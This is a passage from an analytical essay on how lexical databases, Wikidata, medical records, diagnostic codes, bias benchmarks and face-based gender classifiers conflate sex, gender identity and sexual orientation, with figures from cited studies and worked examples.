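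Open English Wordnet, which has updated Princeton's dictionary since 2019, was the best chance of a correction at the source. Its 2024 edition included a large revision of gendered language. *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet* (2025) describes 317 new synsets and changes to more than 400 others. McCrae, Zhu and colleagues gave "policeman" a synset separate from "police officer", added "trophy husband" to match "trophy wife", and replaced "he" with "they" in definitions that applied to anyone. They don't mention "hermaphrodite", "intersex" or "bisexual", and they acknowledge that they treated gender as a binary. The individual changes listed for the 2023 and 2024 editions in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of english-wordnet* don't name these entries either.

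The one sign of change is that, in a 2026 copy of the project's data, DanNet's broad *sexuality* synset has gone from {gender, sex, sexuality} to {gender, sexuality}. Someone seems to have removed "sex", but gender and sexuality are still listed as synonyms. The latest edition of Open English Wordnet, from December 2025, mainly moved proper nouns into a separate resource. It probably still links "hermaphrodite" to "bisexual person", but that is a guess based on the lack of any announced change.

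The link is still in use elsewhere. In April 2026, the entry for *intersex* on Vocabulary.com, a dictionary site for learning new words, gave the bodily definition and, below it, "type of: bisexual, bisexual person".

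## Databases and benchmarks that use one field for several variables

A database schema lists the fields in a database and the values each field can hold. If the schema has one field for both sex and gender, the person entering the data has to choose which to record, and nobody who later trains a model on that field can recover the other. A database designer can therefore merge variables with a single column heading, whereas WordNet's compilers merged them by linking one word to another.

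### Wikidata's "sex or gender"

Wikidata is a free, volunteer-edited database of facts that Wikipedia, researchers and AI developers use. Each person's entry consists of numbered properties, and property 21 (P21) is "sex or gender".

On the day editors created Wikidata's property P21 in February 2013, they changed its English label from "gender" to "sex" and back, according to Betty & Gordon Moore Library's *Wikidata and Gender* (2017). The Italian, Portuguese and Czech labels meant "sex". That December, after a long argument, the editors compromised by using both words. According to Metilli and Paolini's *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata* (2023), the permitted values were at first "male", "female", "intersex" and "unknown", but editors had added genderqueer, transgender male and transgender female by 2017 and permitted 40 values by December 2021.

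Those 40 values covered at least four variables. "Intersex" describes sex characteristics, "assigned female at birth" describes sex assigned at birth, "agender" is a gender identity, and "androgyny" usually refers to gender expression. The list also included "eunuch", which Wikidata classed as an occupation, a social status and a physiological condition. Wikidata classed "hijra" and "two-spirit" as kinds of non-binary gender, which is accurate only if the people concerned think of themselves as non-binary.

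Wikidata editors had used one value that was not on the permitted list, "hermaphrodite", for a snail. Wikidata classed "hermaphrodite" as a kind of intersex, which is at least a bodily category, unlike WordNet's "bisexual person". But a hermaphroditic snail is not intersex, because hermaphroditism is normal for its species.

An editor could enter Ana, the intersex woman in the earlier example, as "female" or as "intersex". "Female" omits her sex characteristics, and "intersex" omits her gender. Wikidata allows two values for one person, but it doesn't mark one as the sex and the other as the gender. If Bea's entry had both "male" and "female", a program could not determine whether Bea was a trans woman or a trans man, or whether an editor had made a mistake.

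Bots entered much of the data. At least seven filled in P21 in the first two years, and by June 2015 it was 93.8 per cent complete. The bots used Wikipedia categories and library databases, but also first names and counts of the pronouns in a person's article, both of which are proxy inference. *Do you care about my gender?* (Metilli, Melis and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of people with gender data at more than nine million and reports significant errors that editors were still reviewing.

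In 2014, Wikidata editors also mistakenly stopped classifying "transgender female" as a kind of "female", so searches for all women left out everyone with the "transgender female" value. Editors restored the link in 2016.

The counts for the smaller groups grew quickly between the early figures in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) and the later ones in Metilli and Paolini.

| Value | People, about 2015 | People, April 2022 |
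| --- | --- | --- |
| Transgender female | 89 | 1,089 |
| Transgender male | 20 | 282 |
| Genderqueer or non-binary | 7 | 585 |
| Intersex | 13 | 132 |

The 585 non-binary people were about 8 in 100,000, while Metilli and Paolini cite an estimate of 360 in 100,000 for the general population. They find the intersex figure harder to interpret because one editor may have used the label to describe a person's body and another to describe a person's identity.

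Wikidata's P21 field was still called "sex or gender" in August 2026, when Kronk (2026) downloaded 6.5 million entries for *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*. Of the 5.2 million people with a P21 value, 71.27 per cent were male, 28.71 per cent female and 0.02 per cent non-binary or trans. The download must have been incomplete, since nine million had been counted two years earlier, but the non-binary or trans share is close to that of 2022, which works out at 0.03 per cent.

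Kronk's last group puts trans women together with non-binary people, so the "female" share excludes anyone whose value is "transgender female". *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) has the same problem in a list of politicians. It merges everyone whose value was not simply male or female into one "non-binary" class because those groups were so small. A trans woman whose value is "transgender female" therefore counts as non-binary, although Wikidata recorded her gender more accurately. The class has 66 people in the English list of about 251,000. Most other studies of Wikidata's gaps consider only men and women, as the review *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) points out.

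Wikidata does keep sexual orientation separate, in property 91, and applies much stricter rules to it. According to *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata*, an editor needs a source in which the person stated their orientation unambiguously, or wide agreement among historians after the person's death. This protects people from guesses, but it also skews the data, because heterosexual people rarely state their orientation. Kronk found an orientation for only 15,240 people, and three quarters of them were not heterosexual, so a developer can't treat them as a representative sample.

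Strict sourcing also leaves out people whose orientation or gender is well documented elsewhere. The study of religious figures looked up the people profiled in an online LGBTQ archive and found Wikidata entries for about a third of them. Of those with entries, excluding heterosexual and cisgender allies, only 18.4 per cent had a value in either property that identified them as queer.

In 2019 some editors proposed splitting P21 into gender and sex. Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys summarise the debate in *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing*. Supporters said sex and gender were different concepts. Opponents said some languages have only one word for both, and that a separate sex field would invite people to harass trans and non-binary people.

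The second objection is strong because, on a public website, a field that listed Bea's sex as male beside her gender would disclose that she was trans to anyone who looked her up. Recording only the gender of living people would avoid this, though editors would still have to agree on how to source it. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Improve understanding and description of Wikidata gender labels*, staff who measure Wikipedia's gender gap accepted that P21 was inaccurate but kept it as "the best option currently available to us".

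### Medical records

Hospitals have a better reason than Wikidata to record bodily traits, but a field marked "sex" may not record them. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) describes three errors researchers make when they train models on medical records.

- Sex confusion is a failure to establish what the field means in a particular dataset. "M" could be the sex assigned at birth, the legal sex, a category for billing or the patient's gender identity.
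- Sex obsession is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the variable that matters most, even where hormones or organs matter more.
- Sex/gender slippage is switching between the words as if they meant the same thing. It is a form of substitution.

The errors can affect how a patient's blood test is interpreted. Suppose Bea has taken oestrogen and a testosterone blocker for two years, and her haemoglobin is 12.5 grams per decilitre. A common rule defines anaemia as below 13 for men and below 12 for women, and the laboratory's software chooses the threshold from the sex field. If the field contains "M", the software flags her as anaemic, and her doctor may look for internal bleeding. If it contains "F", the software treats her result as normal, which is probably right because testosterone is a main reason men have more haemoglobin, and her testosterone is now low.

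If the hospital changes the field to "F" but also uses it to decide whose prostate to check, Bea will drop off the list even though she still has one. Neither letter works for both the blood test and the prostate check. A trans man who takes testosterone and has an "F" in his record faces the opposite risk with the blood test. The software would classify a result of 12.5 as normal and might miss a real anaemia.

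A programmer who never asks where Bea's "M" came from is guilty of sex confusion. One who insists on using her sex assigned at birth to interpret her blood results is showing sex obsession. If the programmer then reports how well the model works for "men", that is slippage. Albert and Delano note that the assumption behind the field fails for many cisgender patients too, since women before and after menopause share an "F" but have very different oestrogen levels.

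Walsh and colleagues (2017) used "gender" to predict suicide attempts from records at Vanderbilt University's medical centre, which began collecting gender identity only in 2017. Albert and Delano conclude that the variable was probably sex. Transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, which a model with only "M" and "F" can't learn. Marcus and colleagues (2019) built a model to find patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV infection. Male sex was one of its six most predictive features, and the model identified no cases among patients marked female. There were too few diagnoses among transgender patients to test the model on them. Albert and Delano found no machine-learning paper using such records that explained how the sex data were collected.

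Some database schemas use the word "gender" for sex. The OMOP Common Data Model is a format that lets researchers combine records from many hospitals. In *Can we migrate from "gender" to "sex" please?*, a thread on its user forum, one participant complains that the format uses "gender" to mean sex assigned at birth. Someone replies that the column `gender_concept_id` contains biological sex, that a patient's gender goes in a different table, and that the wrong name is harmless for anyone who ignores it. Researchers who know about the wrong name can ignore it, but a newcomer who trains an AI model on the column will reasonably assume that it contains gender.

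Even a "birth sex" field can record different things. A public comment on *USCDI v4*, a US list of standard health data fields, points out that people can amend the sex on a birth certificate, either because doctors have learned more about their bodies or to reflect their gender identity. Newer data standards provide separate fields, but they can't clarify what "F" meant in older records.

### Diagnostic codes

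Hospitals also enter diagnoses in medical records as codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Category Q56 in the tenth edition, ICD-10, is "indeterminate sex and pseudohermaphroditism". Its codes include "hermaphroditism", "male pseudohermaphroditism" and "female pseudohermaphroditism", the three classes that Klebs proposed in 1876. American hospitals still use a version of ICD-10, so these terms remain in data that developers use to train medical models.

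ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, replaced the category with "malformative disorders of sex development". A person with both ovarian and testicular tissue now has an "ovotesticular disorder of sex development". The change follows terminology that doctors agreed on in 2006, but people who dislike the word "disorder" will probably dislike "malformative" too.

Like Klebs's rule, the old codes describe only bodies, so they don't merge sex with gender or sexual orientation. They are still a poor way to count intersex people. ICD-10 puts Turner syndrome, Klinefelter syndrome, congenital adrenal hyperplasia and androgen insensitivity under other codes, so a researcher who searched only for Q56 would miss most of the patients.

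### LGBTQ people as one target group

Developers test language models and content filters on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with a scoring rule. Benchmarks that measure hate speech or bias usually sort the examples by the group they mention. If a benchmark has only one group for LGBTQ people, its scores can't show whether a model treats gay and transgender people differently.

ToxiGen, by Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), contains about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, one of which is LGBTQ people. HateXplain, by Mathew and colleagues (2021), contains about 20,000 social media posts. Its annotators chose each post's targets from a list that puts men and women under "gender", and heterosexual and LGBTQ people under "sexual orientation". An annotator who chooses LGBTQ for an attack on trans women therefore records it as an attack on a sexual orientation.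 BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues (2022), tests whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions, and has separate categories for gender identity and sexual orientation.

*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark based on a survey of LGBTQ people about the stereotypes they had encountered. It has 45,540 pairs of sentences, each applying the same stereotype to a queer group in one sentence and a non-queer group in the other. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the queer group, so 50 means no overall preference. The benchmark covers nine overlapping groups, including "Transgender", "Gay" and "LGBTQ".

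In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) translated WinoQueer into German and added 387 sentence pairs based on their survey of 103 queer people. The survey asked about gender identity and sexual orientation in separate questions and let people choose several answers to each. But it listed "intersex" as a gender identity, next to "trans woman" and "agender", and the new pairs have no intersex group.

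| Benchmark | Gender identity separate from orientation? | Intersex group? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen | No, one LGBTQ group | No |
| HateXplain | No, LGBTQ comes under orientation | No |
| BBQ | Yes | No |
| WinoQueer | Mostly, but also has "LGBTQ" and "Queer" groups | No |
| Morch and Braun | Yes in the survey, mostly in the sentence pairs | No, only a survey answer |

WinoQueer also merges the variables, though less obviously. One of its pairs contrasts "LGBTQ people" with "heterosexual people", but Bea, a trans woman attracted to men, belongs to both groups. The pair measures something about orientation but doesn't contrast transgender people with cisgender people.

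The scores of two of Morch and Braun's eight models on the translated WinoQueer show how much a total can hide.

| Group | BLOOM-560m | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transgender | 96.2 | 11.8 |
| Non-binary | 66.3 | 75.6 |
| Gay | 17.6 | 76.5 |
| Bisexual | 20.0 | 32.4 |
| "LGBTQ" | 46.6 | 8.4 |
| All pairs, including other groups | 44.8 | 39.2 |

BLOOM-560m favoured the stereotypes in 96 per cent of the pairs about transgender people, and GPT-2 did so in 77 per cent of those about gay people, although the bottom row shows no overall preference for stereotypes in either model. Transgender and non-binary people appear in only 13 per cent of the pairs, so those pairs have little effect on the total. Testing the word "LGBTQ" is no substitute for testing each group, since BLOOM-560m's score for it is 50 points below its score for transgender people.

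Both models are small and old, so their scores are not a guide to current systems. The scores also depend on the sentences used in the test. On the pairs from the German survey, BLOOM-560m's transgender score was 59.7. Morch and Braun's own averages don't support their conclusion that bias against transgender people was consistently the highest. Non-binary people had the highest average on the translated pairs, and "queer" and "pansexual" both scored above "trans" on the new pairs.

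*Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney et al., 2022) reviewed nearly 200 papers on gender bias in language technology. Most did not define gender, even when they defined bias carefully. Many mixed up sex characteristics, social gender and grammatical gender, and almost none had a model of gender that included non-binary people. Later papers more often acknowledged that gender was complicated, but few changed their methods.

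A newer test includes non-binary people but uses pronouns to stand for gender identity. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, scored 22 models on eleven sets of pronouns, from "he" and "she" to "xe" and "ze". This is a good test of whether a model can handle "xe", but a weaker test of how it treats non-binary people, some of whom use "she".

### When a joint group is justified

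Benchmark designers can defend a joint label by arguing that people who attack LGBTQ people often don't distinguish between them. This argument holds for some sentences. A sentence that calls all LGBTQ people sinful targets the whole group, and an annotator who had to choose between "gay" and "transgender" would be inventing a distinction. Some stereotypes also recur across identities. In the German survey, the most common stereotypes included the claims that being queer is a phase and that people adopt it because of the media. A joint label is correct for such sentences, as long as attacks on a particular group have their own labels.

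The other common defence of pooling is that some groups are too small to analyse separately. Morch and Braun had only 16 examples about demisexual people, who feel sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond. The eight models' scores on them ranged from 15.4 to 100, a difference that could easily be due to which sentences the survey happened to produce. Pooling gives a steadier score, and it is reasonable if the researchers keep the original labels and check that the larger groups within the pool show similar results. In the table above, those groups clearly show opposite results, so pooling would only give a more precise average of them.

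Whether one group is enough also depends on the research question. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) puts lesbian, gay and transgender characters in one group to test whether language models write about queer people differently from everyone else. A joint group is enough to show that they do. In simulated medical appointments, conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health or gender transition. But the group score can't show whether the models raised transition with gay patients or only with transgender ones, which a developer would need to know to fix the problem.

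Neither defence helps intersex people, who are missing from all five benchmarks. A model could do well on each benchmark and still repeat any stereotype about intersex bodies.

Separate labels do carry a risk. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) warns that sorting recordings into strict gender categories could help someone build software that identifies a speaker's gender or sexuality by voice. This is a good reason to restrict who can use the labels, or not to collect them when a project doesn't need them. Merging the labels would give little protection, because a developer could train the same kind of detector on a single "LGBTQ" label.

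## Gender classifiers that work from faces

Automatic gender recognition fills in a "sex or gender" field without asking the person, usually from a photograph of a face, whereas a clerk can ask or check a document. *Gender Recognition Technology* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2021) describes systems that classify people as female or male from their faces or voices. Companies have used them to pick advertisements and count shoppers. In 2019, ticket machines in Berlin used one to give women a discount for Equal Pay Day (Keyes, 2019, *The Body Instrumental*), so a woman misclassified as a man presumably paid full price.

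### From photograph to label

Developers start by collecting faces, mostly from the web. They often use a face detector to find suitable pictures, so anyone the detector misses is left out. Adience, a set of Flickr photographs that researchers use to test age and gender classifiers, has only 302 dark-skinned people among its 2,284. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (Wu, Protopapas and colleagues, 2020) attributes this shortage to face detectors that failed on dark skin.

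Next, someone labels the pictures. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues read the documentation of 92 image databases used for facial analysis. The race categories varied greatly, but for gender they repeatedly found the same two, "male" and "female". Most databases cited no source for their categories, and their creators rarely described how the labels were assigned. A developer therefore often can't tell whether "female" means that the person said she was a woman, that a caption used "she", or that an annotator judged from the picture.

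Developers then train the model on the labels. Suppose annotators supplied them. Let *a* be 1 if the annotator answered "female" and 0 if the answer was "male", and let *q* be the model's output, a number between 0 and 1. The usual penalty for one photograph, called the loss, is

*L* = −[*a* log *q* + (1 − *a*) log(1 − *q*)]

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the annotator's answer. Now take a large group of photographs that look alike to the model, and let *s* be the share that annotators called female. The average loss for the group is

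−[*s* log *q* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)]

The slope of the average loss, −*s*/*q* + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only when *q* = *s*, where the loss is lowest. For example, if annotators called 70 of 100 similar faces female, the average loss is 0.61 when the model outputs 0.7, 0.69 when it outputs 0.5, and 1.39 when it outputs 0.99.

An ideally trained model would output the probability that an annotator would label a face "female" given its pixels. Real models only approximate this. Sex assigned at birth and gender identity affect the output only by affecting how people look, and so how annotators label them.

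If annotators take Ana, the masculine woman in the earlier example, for a man, "male" counts as the correct answer in training, although it contradicts both her sex assigned at birth and her gender. If they take Bea, a feminine trans woman, for a woman, the label matches her gender but not her sex assigned at birth. The model estimates what is usually called perceived gender, and reporting that estimate as "sex" or "gender" substitutes a different attribute for the one estimated.

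Self-reported gender labels are better ground truth. With them, the same formula gives the share of women among people in the dataset who look like the person pictured. For any one person, this still uses appearance as a proxy for gender.

The user sees a label, often with a confidence score. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial services and found no score below 0.5 for the gender a service chose. When the scores for two classes add up to 1, the higher score can't be below 0.5, so the format can't express "neither". Clarifai scored one young woman standing next to a statue at 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that kept only the label would record her as female with no sign of doubt. High scores could mislead too. Clarifai gave a score of 0.951 when it misclassified a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket.

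### What researchers meant by gender

*The Misgendering Machines* (2018), by Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, examined how the people who built these tools understood gender. Keyes searched seven leading journals and conferences in pattern recognition and found 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017, that either developed gender recognition or used it to test a more general method. Keyes checked each for the assumptions that gender is binary, that it can't change, and that it is visible in the body.

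| Assumption | 28 papers focused on gender | 30 other papers | All 58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Immutable | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Physiological | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

The binary figure is the most reliable, because a reader can see how many labels a paper uses. Deciding whether a paper treated gender as immutable took more interpretation, since few papers discussed it. Keyes counted one paper as doing so partly because it listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", but age does change. A more convincing example comes from researchers who wrote of a picture tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig", and did not consider that the person might be transgender.

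Keyes also read 12 human-computer interaction papers that used such tools, mostly to study social media. None of them mentioned transgender people or explained the software's definition of gender. In one, the researchers reported the software's average confidence, 95.22 per cent, to show that it was reliable. In another, they compared its answers with the words people used in their Twitter profiles. The software classified 82 per cent of 2,433 users with words such as "wife" or "mom" as female, and 86 per cent of 2,033 users with words such as "husband" or "dad" as male.

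The two papers used different data, and some profile pictures probably showed somebody else, so the gap between 95 and 82 isn't an exact measurement. But only the second paper compared the software's labels with what people said about themselves. The software calculates a confidence score from the picture, so the score can't show whether a label matches what the person said.

### Commercial services in 2019

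Gender Shades, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known audit of these products. It found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for white men, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), which proposes letting users correct the label.

In 2019, Scheuerman and colleagues tested face analysis services, four of which had a gender classifier, on transgender and non-binary people. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and treated the poster's own hashtag as ground truth. They kept only clear pictures of a single face that was at least three-quarters visible, so the services had good images to work with.

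| Hashtag | Average correct | Microsoft | IBM | Clarifai | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #woman | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| #man | 97.6% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 87.1% | 94.3% | 77.4% | 90.6% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 72.8% | 71.4% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row were certain before any testing, because none of the services could return a correct answer for these people.

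The two rows for trans people help show what the classifiers detected. If the classifiers had detected sex assigned at birth, they would have labelled nearly all the trans women male, but they labelled 87 per cent of them female. They should have done about as well on trans people as on everyone else if they had detected gender identity, but they did worse. These results are what one would expect from software that reproduces annotators' impressions of faces.

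The percentages can't be generalized to all trans people, because people who post under #transman are not a random sample of trans men. Some post because they are in the middle of a change, and one man in the dataset had just restarted testosterone after months without it. The #man and #woman groups may also have included trans people, since many trans men just call themselves men. Scheuerman and colleagues warned against assuming that these two groups were cisgender. The University of Colorado Boulder's press release, *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), nevertheless described them that way, treating a hashtag about gender as information about sex assigned at birth.

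The services often disagreed. Amazon classified a shirtless trans man with scars from chest surgery as female, while the other three classified him as male. All four classified a genderqueer person as female, although the person's caption asked readers, in capital letters, not to use "girl" or "she".

Most of the companies also sold a separate image-labelling tool, which lists whatever it detects in a picture, from furniture to people. It tests each label independently, so the labels can contradict each other. Microsoft's tool labelled one muscular trans man both "man" and "woman", although its face classifier had identified his gender correctly. For another picture, Amazon's face classifier returned "female" with a score of 0.992, while its image labeller returned "female" with a score of 0.612.

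### A third class of faces

Wu and colleagues tried to add the missing answer. Among these studies, theirs most resembles the old "hermaphrodite" category.

The resemblance starts with the paper's description of the problem, which refers to "gender minorities subgroups, such as the LGBTQ and the non-binary population" and so counts gay men and lesbians as a gender minority. To show that LGBTQ people differ in gender expression and grooming, the paper cites a study by Wang and Kosinski that used faces to predict sexual orientation. By this description, a lesbian who dresses like most other women belongs to a group defined by unusual gender expression.

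Wu and colleagues built two collections of photographs. The first had 12,000 images of 168 people, including "21 unique LGBTQ identities". An "identity" in face recognition is one person, and the researchers don't say how many of these 21 people were gay, bisexual or transgender. They merged orientation with gender when they chose and described these people, but all 168 were labelled male or female, so the classifier had no "LGBTQ" output.

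The third class came from the second collection, which had about 2,000 images of 67 public figures from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities. Most of the figures were non-binary, genderfluid or genderqueer. Five were "gender non-conforming", which usually describes expression, and one was "queer", which can refer to gender or to orientation. All three people in the paper's sample pictures are drag performers. A photograph of a drag performer at work shows a stage character, and some drag performers are men or women with no non-binary identity. The class is a catch-all that covers everyone from an agender person to a "third gender" person.

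Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class model that was 94.37 per cent accurate on Adience. Its accuracy fell to 51.67 per cent on the new faces. To improve it, they retrained parts of the model on the new pictures, did the same with a general-purpose image model, and combined the results in an ensemble.

| Test images | Two-class model | Final ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 87.87% | 90.02% |
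| Women | 85.75% | 88.65% |
| Third class | 0% | 91.97% |
| All 1,260 images | 51.67% | 90.39% |

The first model's accuracy fell mainly because it had no correct answer for pictures from the third class, which accounted for 510 of its 609 errors. On the other 750 pictures, it was right 86.8 per cent of the time and the ensemble 89.3 per cent. The overall rise of almost 39 points therefore comes mainly from adding a third label.

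The model may have reached 91.97 per cent by recognising people it had already seen, rather than a look that non-binary people share. The non-binary class contains only 67 people, with about 30 pictures each. Wu and colleagues report how many images they put into the training and test sets, but not whether they kept each person's pictures in the same set. If they split the images at random, almost everyone in the test set was also in the training set. A model trained that way could probably also pick out 67 celebrities born on a Tuesday, even though people born on Tuesdays don't look alike.

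The researchers also collected the third class separately from the men and women, so the pictures may differ in lighting, makeup or quality. A classifier can use such differences, as the ImageNet one did with the artefacts under "Ancient". A fairer test would use people the model had never seen, with non-binary people who aren't performers in the third class and some men and women in stage makeup in the other two.

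Even a genuine 92 per cent would be of little use outside the laboratory. The third class made up 40 per cent of the test images, but Wikidata researchers used an estimate of 360 non-binary people per 100,000 in the general population. If the ensemble wrongly put 5 per cent of men and women in the third class, about half its error rate for them, then among 100,000 people it would correctly label about 331 non-binary people and wrongly add almost 5,000 others. Only about 6 per cent of the people it labelled non-binary would be non-binary.

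George Henry's *Sex Variants* study lacked a properly matched comparison group. Wu and colleagues had comparison groups but didn't match them for makeup, occupation or type of photograph. Unlike most people who looked for the homosexual body, they wanted to stop software from misgendering people, and they acknowledged that gender identity is "not necessarily tied to physical appearances". Yet they planned to place gender identity on a line from femininity to masculinity by measuring gender expression in photographs, including the angle of the head. This would again substitute expression for identity, though on a finer scale.

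### Keyes's objection to adding categories

Two years before that paper, Keyes had argued that more inclusive training data could not repair these tools. In practice, no list of classes could include every non-binary gender, and a system with more classes still assumes that gender shows in a person's appearance. Keyes also objected in principle to tools that assign gender without asking. Trans people know their own gender despite what others assigned to them, and such a tool puts an outside judgment ahead of that knowledge, however many trans people are in its training data.

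Keyes's 2019 essay compares face classifiers with a scale that the endocrinologist Harry Benjamin published in 1966. Benjamin sorted trans patients into six types and recommended hormones and surgery for those he considered "true" transsexuals. He expected these patients to be conventionally feminine or masculine and to live as heterosexuals after treatment, which made sexual orientation part of the test for gender identity. Some patients lied to get treatment. Keyes concludes that an instrument used to control access to something changes what it measures, and that people should reject face classifiers altogether rather than add categories or consent forms.

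The argument from self-knowledge is strong wherever the label replaces a person's own answer, even if the software were almost never wrong. Keyes weakens the case by also claiming that nobody can tell a person's gender from their appearance. Appearance correctly predicts gender for most people, as the 98 per cent result for #woman shows. The comparison with Benjamin is also uneven, since a psychiatrist could refuse someone surgery while a billboard can only show the wrong advertisement. Keyes grants that the effect on each person may be smaller but expects far more encounters with the software.

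### Older sciences of the body

*Auto-essentialization* (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) connects face classifiers to a history that includes the sexologists. The title refers to using automated tools to revive the idea that sex and gender have a fixed essence that an expert can find in the body.

Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna write that European scientists treated a sharp contrast between male and female bodies as a sign of racial superiority. Havelock Ellis claimed that broad hips in women were characteristic of the "highest" races, and he described Jewish men as wide-hipped and Jewish women as narrow-hipped to suggest that Jews were inferior. Other scientists claimed to read character and racial rank from the skull and face. The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso, for example, measured prisoners' heads to support a theory of inborn criminality. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna argue that modern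 classifiers combine the two projects by looking for sex in the face.

They concede that the older scientists mostly looked for sex in other parts of the body, so sexing the face is largely new. They show that the old and new methods are similar more clearly than they show that one influenced the other. There is at least one direct link, though. Keyes quotes the hope, in an early paper on gender recognition, that the technique could "scientifically test the tenets of anthroposcopy (physiognomy)", the supposed art of reading character from faces.

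The first classifiers were also poor evidence for an essence. SexNet, a 1991 program, misclassified 8.1 per cent of faces, compared with 11.6 per cent for human judges. Brunelli and Poggio's 1992 program used 16 facial measurements and classified 87.5 per cent of new faces correctly. Only three measurements carried much weight: eyebrow thickness, the distance between eyebrows and eyes, and nose width. Two of these involve eyebrows, which many people pluck, so the program may partly have measured grooming.

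A defender of the technology could reply that a classifier needs only a correlation, not an essence. The loss function supports this reply, since it measures agreement with the labels and contains no theory of sex. The charge of essentialism therefore applies less to the mathematics than to people's claims about the output. It largely doesn't apply to a developer who calls the output "perceived gender", but it does apply to the operators of Giggle, a women-only app that used face analysis to decide who could join.

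The charge also applies to some security research. A computer scientist built a dataset from YouTube videos in which trans people had recorded the effects of hormone therapy. He used the videos largely without their consent, and later justified the work by asking what would happen if a terrorist took hormones to get past face recognition at a border.

### What the vendors withdrew

Google had no face-based gender classifier, so Scheuerman and colleagues left the company out of their 2019 accuracy comparison. Google's image labeller did return gendered words, however, and labelled a trans man with long hair and red lipstick a "lady". In February 2020 Google told developers that the tool would return "person" instead of labels such as "man" and "woman", because appearance does not reveal someone's gender.

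In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its face service that inferred gender, age and emotional state, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Amazon kept its male/female field. In its documentation, Amazon describes the result as a prediction from the appearance of a face, not a statement of gender identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. That description is accurate, but it only helps if the developers who buy the service read it.

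The 2019 accuracy figures therefore describe products that have since changed or disappeared. The withdrawals also matter less than they would have in 2019, because developers no longer need a special gender classifier. They can prompt a general vision-language model to classify a face by gender, and some of these models are small enough to run without a vendor's permission.

### Labels for 200 million people

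In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used such models to label LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models. A detector found 276.8 million people in the images. The team excluded those who appeared too small to label reliably, which left 199.9 million.

Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of three million people as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". "Mixed" meant that the frame contained people of different genders, not that one person looked androgynous. The team chose 100,000 pictures from this sample, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used them to train and test a smaller classifier, which then labelled everybody.

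The classifier scored 97.2 per cent on its test pictures, but the correct answers were taken to be the labels the three models agreed on. The team had also discarded most of the pictures on which the models disagreed, and these were probably the hardest. In the loss function, the three models take the place of a human annotator, so the classifier estimates how likely they are to agree on "female". When two human annotators checked 648 images, they and the classifier never gave opposite genders. The classifier sometimes labelled people who were mostly hidden, apparently from their clothes.

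Girrbach and colleagues give two reasons for keeping perceived gender binary. They argue that pictures don't show whether someone is non-binary, so that label would depend on a subjective and culturally specific reading of the person's gender expression. They also point out that current methods hardly ever produce the label. One vision-language model rarely used it, and human annotators of another dataset chose it for fewer than 1 per cent of people. They admit that their choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets.

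The first reason would also rule out the category "man", because a picture doesn't show that someone identifies as a man either. The second reason is better. If the variable is what viewers perceive, and viewers almost never perceive a stranger as non-binary, then a nearly binary result is accurate, but it doesn't measure how many non-binary people are in the pictures.

For some purposes, perceived gender is the right thing to measure. In a study of where image models get their stereotypes, Girrbach and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the people in LAION-400M looked male and 35 per cent female, and that men appeared with crime-related words 57 per cent more often than their share of the images would predict. They also found that how often words for social roles appeared with pictures of men or women predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in how strongly trained models linked those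 words to each gender.

Nobody could have done this by asking the people in the photographs, and an image model learns from their appearance anyway. Generated images have nobody to ask. If a program draws 95 men and five women when someone requests pictures of sailors, those figures have an appearance but no sex assigned at birth or gender identity. Even Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna accept that tightly limited uses that increase equity for marginalised groups might avoid some of the problems they describe.

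The labels record perceived gender and don't distinguish a trans woman labeled "female" from other women, so nobody can use them to find out whether a model treats trans women worse. The labels could also help someone profile real people. Girrbach and colleagues prohibit that use and release the gender labels and the classifier only on request, but they openly publish the machine-written descriptions of each person, many of which begin by calling the person a man or a woman.

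## Inferring and depicting sexual orientation from faces

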